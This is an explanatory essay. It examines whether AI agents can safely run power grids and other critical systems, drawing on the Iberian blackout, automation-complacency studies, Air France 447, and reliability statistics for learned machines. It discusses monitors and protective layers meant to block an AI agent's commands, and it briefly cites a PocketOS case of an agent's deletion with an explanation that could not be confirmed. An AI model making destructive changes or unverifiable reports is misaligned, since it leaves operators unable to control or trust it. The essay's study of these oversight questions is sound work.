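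During the morning, operators switched equipment by hand more than 100 times to manage the voltage and the oscillations. The voltage reacted unusually strongly to their actions and to changes in output, at one point moving by about 45 kilovolts in five minutes. This sensitivity was probably the best sign of danger, but detecting it required comparing each change with how a healthy grid would have responded. According to pv magazine, the operators also had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying. They lacked information as well as judgement, and an AI agent with the same screens would have lacked that information too.

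The operators could have used other equipment, including hydroelectric plants. Spain has about 20 gigawatts of hydroelectric capacity, and many units had shut down that morning in response to market prices. EPRI found that units were available and that operators used many of them to restore power after the blackout. Hydroelectric plants start quickly, can absorb reactive power and often help to reduce oscillations. EPRI asks why nobody restarted them between 11:06 and 12:32, but does not claim that doing so would have prevented the blackout. This is the best evidence from the blackout for a more capable adviser, because the plants were available and there was almost an hour and a half to act.

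Because of the oscillations, the operators then faced two problems with conflicting remedies. They followed a protocol that France and Spain had agreed, and it worked, but cutting exports and reconnecting lines left each line carrying less power. They had also disconnected some shunt reactors while the voltage was low during the oscillations. A machine that simulated every action before recommending it might have found a response that dealt with both problems. But its model would have needed to include thousands of small rooftop solar systems that operators could not monitor, and protective equipment with settings that did not match the rules. Without those details, it might have recommended the same actions.

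By 12:22 the grid looked calmer. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* reports that, one minute before the blackout, the voltage on the main grid was below 420 kilovolts and there was no notable oscillation. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) reproduces the panel's later comparison of the day's events with the official European criteria for classifying incidents. The oscillations before the blackout met none of the criteria. Even the final surge did not count as a voltage incident, because it kept the voltage more than 10% above normal for only 16 seconds and the criteria require more than 30. The criteria are meant for reporting incidents, not for raising alarms, but an agent that used them to decide whether to call a person would have called nobody until the plants began to disconnect.

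The operators had 57 seconds between 12:32:00 and the first disconnection at Granada. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing for journalists, reports that about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32 and that manual switching was too slow to add the rest. The panel recommends automatic switching, which requires only a fixed-rule device that connects a reactor when the voltage passes a set value. An AI agent could have done the same switching, but the operators needed speed, so its greater capability would have added little.

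Red Eléctrica (2025) emphasized instead that the reactors had worked correctly but could not replace the continuous adjustment that some generators should have provided. Red Eléctrica has an obvious interest in blaming the generators, but the panel agrees with part of its account. The panel found that several large conventional generators had met their reactive power targets less often than the rules required. It also found that the rules did not specify how quickly generators should respond, and that the companies paid no penalty for falling short.

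After Granada, the next large loss came within 19 seconds, and Spain began to fall out of step with Europe three seconds later. No person could have diagnosed the failure in that time. A fast machine might have, but in the centre and south of Spain it could have controlled little besides the conventional generators already running. Spain had installed only a few of the devices that other countries use to adjust reactive power automatically, all of them in the north. Some solar and wind plants also disconnected at voltages they should have tolerated. The panel's simulations suggest that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. ENTSO-E says the technology to fix the missing equipment and incorrect settings is already available.

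One automatic safeguard did disconnect customers when the frequency fell, which is the right response to a shortage of power. It worked as designed but did not stop the collapse. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which can raise the voltage, and EPRI thinks this may have made the problem worse. The safeguard followed fixed rules, but its mistake resembled the one Hochstein expects from agents, because it applied the remedy for a familiar failure to an unfamiliar one. An agent that had learned from earlier blackouts might well have done the same.

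People also favoured familiar explanations. Some commentators blamed the blackout on a lack of inertia, the resistance of heavy spinning generators to sudden changes in frequency. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, from the UK Energy Research Centre, rejects this and quotes the panel's finding that even much higher inertia would not have kept Spain synchronised with the European grid. An agent that made the same mistake might have spent the last hour before the blackout adding inertia when the grid needed to absorb reactive power. Some actions, such as starting more conventional generators, would have done both, so a wrong diagnosis could still have led to a useful action.

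Although the blackout was described as the "first of its kind", the panel noted that its root causes were remarkably similar to those of a 2024 incident in southeast Europe, according to Power Magazine. That gives some support to Tane's side, because an agent would not have needed to imagine the whole cascade. It could have read the report on the earlier incident, noticed the swings of 22 and 24 April, and warned that Spain was short of generators that could control the voltage. People could have made that connection too, but an agent can read every such report and compare it with the grid's condition every day.

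### Results that would favour each side

Tane's case would be much stronger if, in a secret test of unfamiliar failures, agents made the failures worse no more often than experienced engineers did and called for help early enough for people to act. Records from live services would then have to show the same result for agents that make repairs without approval. A long run of successful repairs would not be enough if nearly all the faults were familiar.

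Hochstein's prediction would gain support if newer agents repaired more faults overall but still went wrong on the same share of unfamiliar ones, or if they called for help less often because they were more confident. Reports of engineers having to undo an agent's repairs before they could find the original fault would also support it. A single such incident would confirm his prediction, but it would not show that agents are worse than people, since the operators at Three Mile Island also made an unfamiliar failure worse.

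Researchers could run a similar comparison for power grids by putting agents and experienced operators in charge of a simulated grid that resembles Spain's on the morning of 28 April, and stopping the test at 12:22. They would have to change the details, because newer models may have been trained on the panel's report. If the agents asked for hydroelectric plants or reactors more often than the operators did, that would favour Tane. But the test would also need to include hundreds of ordinary mornings, because an agent that asked for extra plants every day would otherwise pass without recognising a problem.

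## Whether people can step in when the machine fails

Tane and Hochstein disagree about whether an AI agent will call for help in time, but both assume that the engineer it calls will be able to help. Designers of automation have relied on that assumption for decades. They give a machine the routine work and keep a person nearby for human takeover, when the person must resume control because the automation has failed or reached its limits. Psychologists have studied takeover mostly in cockpits and process plants, and have found that automation can make people worse at it.

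### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and cockpits, is the classic statement of the problem. A designer who considers operators unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operators are left with whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection of difficult tasks. They also have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

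Even a highly motivated person can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Owners therefore install alarms, but then somebody has to notice if an alarm stops working. Making operators write readings in a log doesn't help much, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Operators are also expected to check the machine's decisions, but they can't do this as it makes them, because the owners installed it to decide faster and weigh more information than a person can. An automatic controller can also hide a fault, by compensating for it, until the fault is beyond anyone's control.

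Taking over is harder still. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few actions, and the output settles smoothly. A beginner overshoots, and the process swings around the target. Someone who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner again, and may not be able to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own corrections. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. Since a machine usually hands over control because something is wrong, an operator who is out of practice then needs more skill than usual.

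Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs help, may require the greatest spending on training. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on skills their operators had learned by running them manually, and that the next generation of operators would lack those skills. AI agents may now rely in the same way on skills that people learned by doing the work themselves. *AI and the ironies of automation*, an essay by a software practitioner, applies her paper to the people who are supposed to monitor these agents.

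Her paper draws on other people's studies and includes no new experiment. Later researchers have tested parts of her argument separately, and some parts have held up better than others.

### Missed failures

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave 24 adults three tasks to do at once on a simple flight simulator. Participants kept a target centred with a joystick, moved fuel between tanks, and supervised a program that monitored four gauges. In every ten-minute block, 16 faults appeared on the gauges. The program corrected most of them, and the participant had ten seconds to catch each of the others.

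For half the participants, the program caught the same number of faults in every block, either 14 or 9. For the rest, the number alternated between 14 and 9. People with the changeable program were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed. People with the steady program caught far fewer, and it made no significant difference whether their program caught 14 or 9. When the researchers switched the program off for the last 20 minutes, the steady-program group improved but did not catch up.

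Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments of this kind with 40 people. The gap between the groups opened after about 20 minutes. But when people only had to watch the gauges, whichever program they had, they caught the faults it missed very efficiently. Complacency therefore seems to be more a choice about where to look than laziness. Busy people stop checking whatever seems to work without them, which is a problem for owners who automate one job so that the operator can do two others.

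Even the better program missed one fault in eight, so neither was dependable by industrial standards. People would presumably watch a protective relay or an autopilot less closely than they watched these programs, but these experiments can't show how many of its failures they would miss.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of such research, finds that experts become complacent too and that simple practice doesn't cure it. It also finds that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, in which people follow a machine's bad advice or overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In an experiment published in 2023 and led from Cologne, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The most experienced group classified about 82% correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 46% when it was wrong.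 The least experienced group classified only about 20% correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Most of the radiologists could have read the images correctly without help.

### Losing track of the situation

SA Technologies defines situation awareness as perceiving what is around you, understanding it, and predicting what it will do next. In 1995, the engineer Mica Endsley and her colleague Esin Kiris tested whether automation reduces it. People made navigation decisions using an expert system, a program that gives specialised advice, and then the system failed. People with low situation awareness were slower to decide after the failure. Those who had kept more control beforehand lost less awareness. The researchers thought the most likely cause of the loss was switching from making decisions to watching them being made.

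Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory, who study automation for new nuclear plants, measured the effect in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (2015). They had 16 laboratory employees run a simulated chemical plant whose structure resembled that of a small reactor serving two customers. Four had worked as process operators, but none took part as a licensed reactor operator. Each participant used four arrangements. In the intermediate one, the computer proposed each correction and the person confirmed or dismissed it. In the adaptable one, the person chose which groups of tanks to hand to the computer.

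The table gives the average number of seconds for which the process was outside its limits.

| Arrangement | Minute after a routine change in the customer's order | Minute after a pump fault | Emergency shutdowns per pump fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 8.0 | 5.8 | 0.06 |
| Intermediate | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.06 |
| Adaptable | 2.2 | 11.9 | 0.11 |
| Automatic | 1.0 | 16.7 | 0.13 |

Automation reduced the time spent outside the plant's limits by seven seconds after a routine change and increased it by about eleven after a fault. On these figures, a plant with at least two routine changes for every fault would spend less time outside its limits under automatic control. But total time is a poor measure for a plant where routine errors waste some product and a mishandled fault can injure people. Shutdowns after a fault were also about twice as frequent under automatic control as under manual control.

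Lost awareness may not explain all of the eleven seconds, because someone whose pump was on automatic had the extra step of switching it to manual before adjusting it. Le Blanc and colleagues also report poorer situation awareness with more automation. But when they froze the screen and asked which of seven readings were out of range, participants averaged 6.92 out of 7, so the test was too easy to leave much room for a difference between levels of automation.

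### Losing skill

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and removed the automation piece by piece. The pilots had flown an average of nearly 18,000 hours. Eleven at least sometimes practised with the autopilot off, but only two also switched off the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer. None practised navigating without the flight management computer.

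The pilots mostly handled the aircraft well. With both aids off during the arrival, they strayed from the assigned course once in 48 opportunities and from the assigned speed seven times, compared with four times under the autopilot. They had much more trouble thinking ahead. When they had to navigate by older radio beacons, seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and six did not fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

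The researchers also made instruments fail and disabled the usual warnings of such failures. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five did not compare it with the other altimeters, and all five left their assigned altitude. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots who stop following what the computer is doing gradually lose the ability to do the same tasks themselves.

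Bainbridge's expectation that manual control would deteriorate therefore needs correcting. A well-learned physical skill seems to survive years of automation fairly well, but the ability to work out where the aircraft is and what has broken survives less well. However, nobody had tested these pilots before they flew automated aircraft, so some may never have had that ability.

A 2025 study of endoscopists does include a measurement from before the doctors started using AI. Four centres in Poland introduced an AI that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The researchers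 did not assign patients at random, and the patients or the workload may have changed between the two periods, so the AI may not have caused the whole fall. If the AI did cause most of it, a perceptual skill built up over thousands of examinations can weaken within months.

### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that ice crystals had blocked the pitot probes, the tubes used to measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed, and the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight controls switched to a mode without their usual protection against stalling.

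| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| First seconds | The co-pilot at the controls pulls the nose up and the aircraft begins to climb |
| About 45 seconds | The stall warning begins to sound continuously, and goes on for 54 seconds |
| About 1 minute | The speed readings blocked by ice have recovered |
| About 1½ minutes | The captain returns to the cockpit |
| Under 4½ minutes | The aircraft hits the sea, killing all 228 people on board |

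The crew faced conflicting speeds, a series of fault messages, and flight director bars that disappeared and came back, at times indicating that the nose should go up. Once the aircraft was falling with its nose very high, its computers rejected the airspeed readings as too low to be valid, and the stall warning stopped. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The BEA concluded that the crew never recognised the stall. Neither co-pilot had been trained to fly the aircraft manually at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

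When the autopilot disconnected, the pilots lacked an understanding of the situation and practice in that kind of flying. Complacency in watching the automation mattered little here, because the disconnection was obvious. The pilots had at most four and a half minutes, but the useful time was shorter, because the aircraft was close to a stall within a minute and recovery became harder with every second after that.

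The crew could have prevented the accident after control passed to them. Other Airbus crews had lost their speed readings in cruise and kept control, and holding the nose and engine power roughly where they were would have been enough. Casner and colleagues simulated a similar blockage of a 747's speed measurement with 16 experienced pilots. Fifteen followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, but 14 responded to the first warning by lowering the nose, and 15 worked out what was wrong. Half of the pilots still set the warning off at least four times.

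The crew might not have needed to take over. A program that kept the pitch and engine power steady for a minute, while alerting the pilots to the loss of speed readings, could have carried the aircraft through the ice. Instead, the designers had made the autopilot disconnect whenever its data were unreliable.

### Practice and training

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them time on a simulator if that was impractical. Practice seems to help. In the Idaho experiment, participants had already trained for a day, but the average time outside the limits after a pump fault fell from 15.1 seconds on the first day of testing to 8.1 on the fourth.

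The practice has to cover the right skills, though. A pilot who switches off the autopilot and follows the flight director practises manual control but little judgement. Casner and colleagues recommend more frequent practice in navigation and diagnosis, some of which pilots could do on an ordinary computer. A grid operator might similarly practise by working out the next switching action before looking at the machine's recommendation. That takes a few minutes each time, and managers who bought the machine to save those minutes may not allow it.

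Training for rare failures has a worse record. Pilots who reported practising with puzzling instrument readings did no better in the simulator than those who did not. Casner and colleagues think such training may cover only a few familiar failures. As Bainbridge pointed out, nobody can rehearse a fault that nobody knows about. But an instructor can use faults unknown to the trainee and teach general ways of narrowing down a problem instead of specific responses. Bainbridge thought it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the control room to provide intelligence.

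### Explanation and shared control

Another remedy is to have the machine show what it is doing and why. Slides on a NASA website argue that such transparency supports situation awareness and can therefore reduce the problems that follow when heavy automation fails. But Bainbridge had noticed that if people are to follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even when those are not the best ones. A learned model that considers thousands of readings at once may not use a method that people could follow. An AI agent can explain itself in plain English, but the explanation may be impossible to confirm, as at PocketOS. Even an accurate explanation takes time to read, so it can help during an outage that lasts hours but is of little use to a crew that has 45 seconds.

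Owners can also vary how much the machine does. In another experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, 18 people switched every ten minutes between doing all three simulator jobs and leaving one to the computer. Automating one job improved some of their other work, and they were no worse at the automated job when they took it back. The benefit shrank as they gained experience, and ten minutes is a very short time away from a task.

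The results from Idaho are less encouraging. Letting people choose what to delegate was supposed to combine the efficiency of automation with the alertness of manual control. It gave most of the efficiency, but after a fault the process spent about twice as long outside its limits as it did under manual control. Having people approve each correction, the intermediate arrangement, was almost as good as manual control after a fault and only slightly better after a routine change. Operators may have to choose between efficiency and alertness.

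Approving a machine's suggestions keeps people involved only if they think about what they approve. Reviewing suggestions based on SMART's forecasts should keep the FAA's local managers familiar with the traffic, but if the suggestions are nearly always good, the managers may come to accept them the way the radiologists did.

### Doing without the human backup

Bainbridge accepted part of the case for running a good enough machine without human backup, given how unreliable people are in that role. She wrote that a failure that develops within seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the consequences would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. When people have several minutes, they can work out what is happening and act. If they have less time than that but more than a few seconds, a well-rehearsed manual response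 can delay the failure while they do so. The FAA had enough time to order its ground stop, but nobody had time to act in the last seconds of the Iberian blackout.

Supporters of full automation can go further and argue that a human backup sometimes does harm, as when one crew at Überlingen obeyed the controller instead of TCAS. As machines improve, the balance could shift against the person, as these invented figures for a million hours of operation show:

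| | Machine failures | Failures a person puts right | Accidents caused by mistaken takeovers | Accidents with a person | Accidents without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present machine | 100 | 60 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Machine that fails a tenth as often | 10 | 3 | 10 | 17 | 10 |

In the second row, the person corrects a smaller share of the failures because they have less practice and less reason to pay attention. The result depends heavily on the number of mistaken takeovers. If that number also fell to a tenth, there would be eight accidents with a person and ten without, so the backup would still be worth having. Few operators publish figures for either rescues or mistaken takeovers.

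Rescues like the one aboard the Lion Air jet are particularly easy to overlook. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers treat variation in what people do as a liability to eliminate or control, even though training, procedures and automation would seldom work without it. A company that removes its operators will find out only afterwards how often their improvising prevented an accident.

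To justify removing the person, a machine's builders would have to show that it has fewer accidents alone than with a trained person beside it. Most comparisons use an easier test, which is whether the machine has fewer accidents than a person working alone. The evidence would have to cover failures of the machine's own sensors, software and power supply, as well as failures nobody had anticipated. The machine would also need a safe state to fall back to when it reached its limits. A driverless taxi can usually pull over, but a power grid has no equivalent, so its owners would need a protective layer that could keep the electricity flowing with neither the machine nor a person in charge.

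## How much evidence it takes to trust a machine with safety

The most direct way to show that a machine can run safely without a person is to run it for a long time and count its failures. This works well for machines that may fail now and then, but badly where a failure could kill hundreds of people, because the permitted failure rates are too low to measure. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives three examples of such strict limits. Critical systems on airliners must have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A safety processor for urban trains had to fail less than once in a trillion hours. A key computer in an FAA air traffic control project could be out of service for only three seconds a year. An outage as long as the ground stop of 13 November would use up about 5,000 years of that allowance.

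### The arithmetic of failure-free testing

If a machine fails at a constant average rate of r failures an hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. After a run of t hours without failure, testers can find a 95% upper bound on r by finding the rate at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−rt) equal to 0.05 gives rt ≈ 3.0, so the upper bound is about 3/t failures an hour.

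| Failure rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one machine | Time with 10,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 3 hours |
| One in a million hours | 3 million | 340 years | 12½ days |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 34 years |

These figures assume the machine never fails during the test. If it fails once, the bound rises to about 4.7/t, and the testers need 58% more hours to bring it back down to the same level.

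A limit of one failure in a billion hours seems reasonable for a critical aircraft system. Littlewood and Strigini point out that at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, does the same calculation for driverless cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that its cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12½ years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. A few million miles would be enough for injuries and minor crashes, because they are much more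 common.

Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles on their own when Kalra and Paddock wrote. Waymo has since passed 220 million miles, but it got there by carrying passengers, so the public took part in the test.

A national power grid is a single system, so its owner can't gather evidence from many copies at once, as the owner of a fleet can. To show that a machine causes a blackout no more than once in 50 years, the grid's owner would need to run it for 150 years without it causing one.

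### The chance of another failure-free run

Littlewood and Strigini asked how long a machine that has run for t hours without failing will probably keep going. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence comes in. For an assessor who starts with almost no knowledge of the failure rate, the chance of another s hours without failure is t/(t + s).

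After 1,000 hours without failure, the machine therefore has a 50% chance of completing another 1,000. It has a 91% chance of completing another 100 hours and a 9% chance of completing another 10,000. An owner who wanted a 99% chance of 40 years without failure would first have to test the machine for nearly 4,000 years without a failure.

An assessor with good reason to trust the design can start with more confidence in it, but the test then adds little. Littlewood and Strigini describe an assessor who wants an even chance that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only 1,000. The assessor must more or less believe the system has that chance before the test begins.

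### Debugging and duplicate programs

A program becomes more reliable as engineers repair the faults that testing reveals, but it improves more and more slowly because they find the most frequent faults first. In one military command system, the average time between failures grew less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

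Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, extended the trend from an experiment with six programs. They estimated that engineers would have to test each program for between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find the last fault that mattered, if the program could have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight.

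Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined having separate teams write three versions of a program and letting the versions vote. Suppose each version gives a wrong answer once in a million runs. If their errors are independent, two versions will be wrong on the same run about three times in a trillion. At one run a second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours.

The calculation depends entirely on the versions failing independently, which testing can't establish. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours, hundreds of times more often than independence would predict. A 100-year test would still have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Experiments with less reliable programs had already found that versions written by separate teams fail together much more often than independence predicts.

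### Why learned machines are harder to test

The 3/t rule assumes that the machine and its surroundings stay the same. Companies often retrain or replace learned models, and after retraining, engineers can't easily tell which behaviour has changed. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated how much of the old evidence still counts after an update. In their example, a driverless car has completed 69 million miles without a death, just enough to show that it is as safe as a human driver. If the company then updates the car, and an assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the car needs another 19 million miles. A fleet that drove five million miles a month would take nearly four months to cover them, and by then the company might have updated the car again.

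If the assessor is only 80% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs 170 million miles, more than the old one did. The old version needed fewer because the assessor was already 90% confident in its design. For the new version, the assessor has only the comparison with the old one to start from, and the method assumes the least favourable case for the remaining 20%.

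Conditions also change. Littlewood and Strigini warned that the same program can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers had no way to predict its reliability at one site from tests at another. A voltage controller that has worked for five years may face a different grid once solar farms and data centres connect to it.

Large fleets also give less evidence about shared failures than the table suggests. Suppose a model fails only in a type of storm that covers the whole country once every 20 years. Ten thousand copies running for 34 years add up to 340,000 years of operation, but the fleet goes through such a storm only once or twice.

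Poor records can waste the experience companies do have. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to interrupt a driverless car's plan. In their example, the monitor raises two false alarms and misses two dangers in 50,000 decisions. A log that recorded only "four failures" would not distinguish the two kinds of mistake. They found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

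A successful intervention is also hard to confirm. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, someone has to work out, usually in a simulation, what the car would have done otherwise. A device that blocks an AI agent's commands on a power grid would raise the same problem.

### Evidence from design and proof

If testing can't supply enough confidence, some of it has to come from other evidence, such as the past success of the method used to build the system. That success is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a company has built ten systems by the same method and all ten met their safety target. If nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next system an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it, which is far too low for a reactor.

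Mathematical proof can do better on small, well-understood problems, and engineers can make proof easier by planning for it. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler recommend limiting the number of interacting components that a reliability analysis has to include. But as with Dalrymple's proposal, a proof holds only if the model is accurate. Littlewood and Strigini, looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), wrote that proof methods had improved but that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Without that record, it is hard to say how much confidence a proof deserves.

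Zhao and colleagues use a method called conservative Bayesian inference to combine this kind of evidence with test results. The assessor needs to state only one belief that the evidence can support, such as "I am 90% confident that this car is 100 times safer than a human driver," rather than a complete set of beliefs. The method then uses whichever complete set consistent with that statement gives the least favourable result.

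In this example, the assessor starts 90% confident that the car is safe. The least favourable case is that the other 10% falls on a car only just worse than a human driver, because such a car is the hardest to detect. The odds that the car is safe start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, so the test has to roughly double them. An assessor who starts at 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9, which the test has to multiply by 171.

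| Confidence in the design before testing | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence that the car is as safe as a human driver |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | about 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The 10% and 90% figures come from Zhao and colleagues, and the others follow from the same formula. The last row shows the method's weakness, which is that an assessor who is confident enough beforehand doesn't need a test at all. A dispute about safety then becomes a dispute about whether the starting figure is justified, though the assessor does at least have to state it. A failure also greatly increases the mileage needed. After one death, an assessor who began at 90% would need 3.9 billion miles to support a claim of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles.

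### Simulation and staged deployment

Simulation makes it easy to run a machine for millions of hours. By 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven about 20 million on roads. Butler and Finelli found that accelerated testing could work for a machine that acts rarely. If it receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, enough cases for their aircraft target would take about 16 days to run. At that speed, a flight control system that handles ten inputs a second would run no faster in testing than in flight.

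Faster computers have since made long simulated tests practical for more machines. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that the doubt is then about the simulator and whatever decides which answers are correct. If there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out the interaction that matters, no number of simulated hours can raise confidence above 99%. For example, a simulator built from the Spanish operators' records would probably have left out many of the rooftop solar systems involved in the Iberian blackout.

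Another approach, called confidence bootstrapping, is to release the machine gradually and use each stage as evidence for the next. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) reports that Bishop and colleagues consider this inevitable for driverless cars, because any claim of safety made before release has a real chance of being wrong. Their method calculates how much further operation the evidence so far can support, which limits the risk while there is little operating experience.

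Extending a machine's use in stages does not make the machine safer. Suppose an operator knows only that a machine has run for 1,000 hours without failing. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, it has a 95% chance of running for another 53 hours without a failure. The operator could then allow a slightly longer stage at the same risk, and so on. Reaching 10,000 hours would take 45 stages, and the chance of completing them all without a failure is only 10%, the same as if the operator had committed to the full period at the start. The benefit of stages is that an early failure affects few people and the operator can stop. This works better for taxis in one suburb than for a machine that balances a whole power grid, because the operator could hardly install it on 1% of the grid.

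### Moving the proof to a protective layer

Engineers can also add a protective layer, such as the simple controller in Simplex, so that the learned machine doesn't need an extremely low failure rate. They then need much less evidence to show that the machine is reliable enough.

If the target is one dangerous failure in ten million hours, testing the learned machine alone would take 30 million failure-free hours, or 3,400 years. With a protective layer, a dangerous failure happens only if the machine approaches the limit and the layer then fails. The two together meet the target if the machine approaches the limit at most once in 1,000 hours and the layer fails at most once in 10,000 such occasions. By the same rule of three, showing that the machine meets its rate takes 3,000 hours, about four months, in which it never approaches the limit. Showing that the layer meets its rate takes 30,000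 successful tests, which would take three weeks at one a minute.

This shortcut works only if the layer and the machine share no weakness, such as reliance on the same faulty meter. The tests must also resemble the emergencies the machine would actually cause, and the machine must not change so much that it approaches the limit far more often. Even then, the calculation covers only dangers the layer can recognise, which excludes mistakes like the deletion at PocketOS.

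Zhao and colleagues recommend a similar division for cars. A subsystem that only brings the car to a safe stop is fairly simple and may not need machine learning, so engineers can check it by established methods. That check could justify much of the 90% confidence in their example.

### Whether the standard is fair to machines

Trainee air traffic controllers don't have to work three billion hours without a mistake to qualify. Supporters of automation can reasonably object that people have run dangerous systems for a century without meeting such a standard, and that if the machine is already better, people will die unnecessarily while we wait for proof. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads. If self-driving cars only 10% safer than human drivers had replaced every driver that year, they would have prevented about 3,300 of those deaths.

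Littlewood and Strigini accept a version of this objection. They give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons make so many mistakes that a moderately reliable robot could reduce the risk, and could also operate where they cannot. Testing can settle such cases. If operators make a serious mistake once in 10,000 hours, 30,000 hours of testing can show that a machine does no worse.

The objection is weaker where people and their equipment together already keep accident rates very low. Jet airliners have a mid-air collision about once in 650 million flight hours. A machine that took over the whole job of keeping them apart would need almost two billion flight hours without a collision, or 26 years of the world's jet traffic, to show that it did as well. Human controllers never had to prove their safety in advance, but the present system has a safety record. Mistakes by different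 controllers are also less likely to coincide than mistakes by copies of the same model.

A fair rule would be to require the machine to match whatever it replaces. That is easy to test for a tool that suggests reroutes, but it is an extremely demanding standard for a machine that replaces the controllers, the pilots' backup and the collision alarms together.

### Safety cases

No single kind of evidence is enough, so engineers combine several in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Older rules mainly required a company to show that it had followed approved practices, but in a safety case it has to argue directly that its particular system is safe. The table outlines a safety case for the solar grid with an AI voltage controller and a simple backup.

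| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI rarely approaches the voltage limits | 3,000 hours of supervised operation | An update to the AI, or new solar farms on the line |
| The backup keeps the voltage within limits | A proof and 30,000 tests | A real line that differs from the model |
| The monitor reads the true voltage | Comparison with separate meters | One technician miscalibrating all the meters |
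| The protection stays in working order | Inspection records | Managers postponing maintenance |

The last column is the most useful because it shows the operator when to stop relying on the argument. For example, if a new solar farm connects, someone has to recheck the first claim.

In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini wrote that they would now put much more emphasis on doubt about the argument for a machine's safety. A small doubt can matter more than the claimed failure rate. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a machine fails once in a billion hours, but allows a 1% chance that the argument is wrong and the machine fails once in 100,000. The expected failure rate is then about one in ten million hours, a hundred times worse than the claim. Finding the mistake in the argument would change that rate far more than improving the claim to one in a trillion, which would hardly affect it.

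A company also writes its own safety case, and it has an interest in the conclusion. An independent assessor therefore needs the logs and test results as well as the document.

### What standards and regulators require

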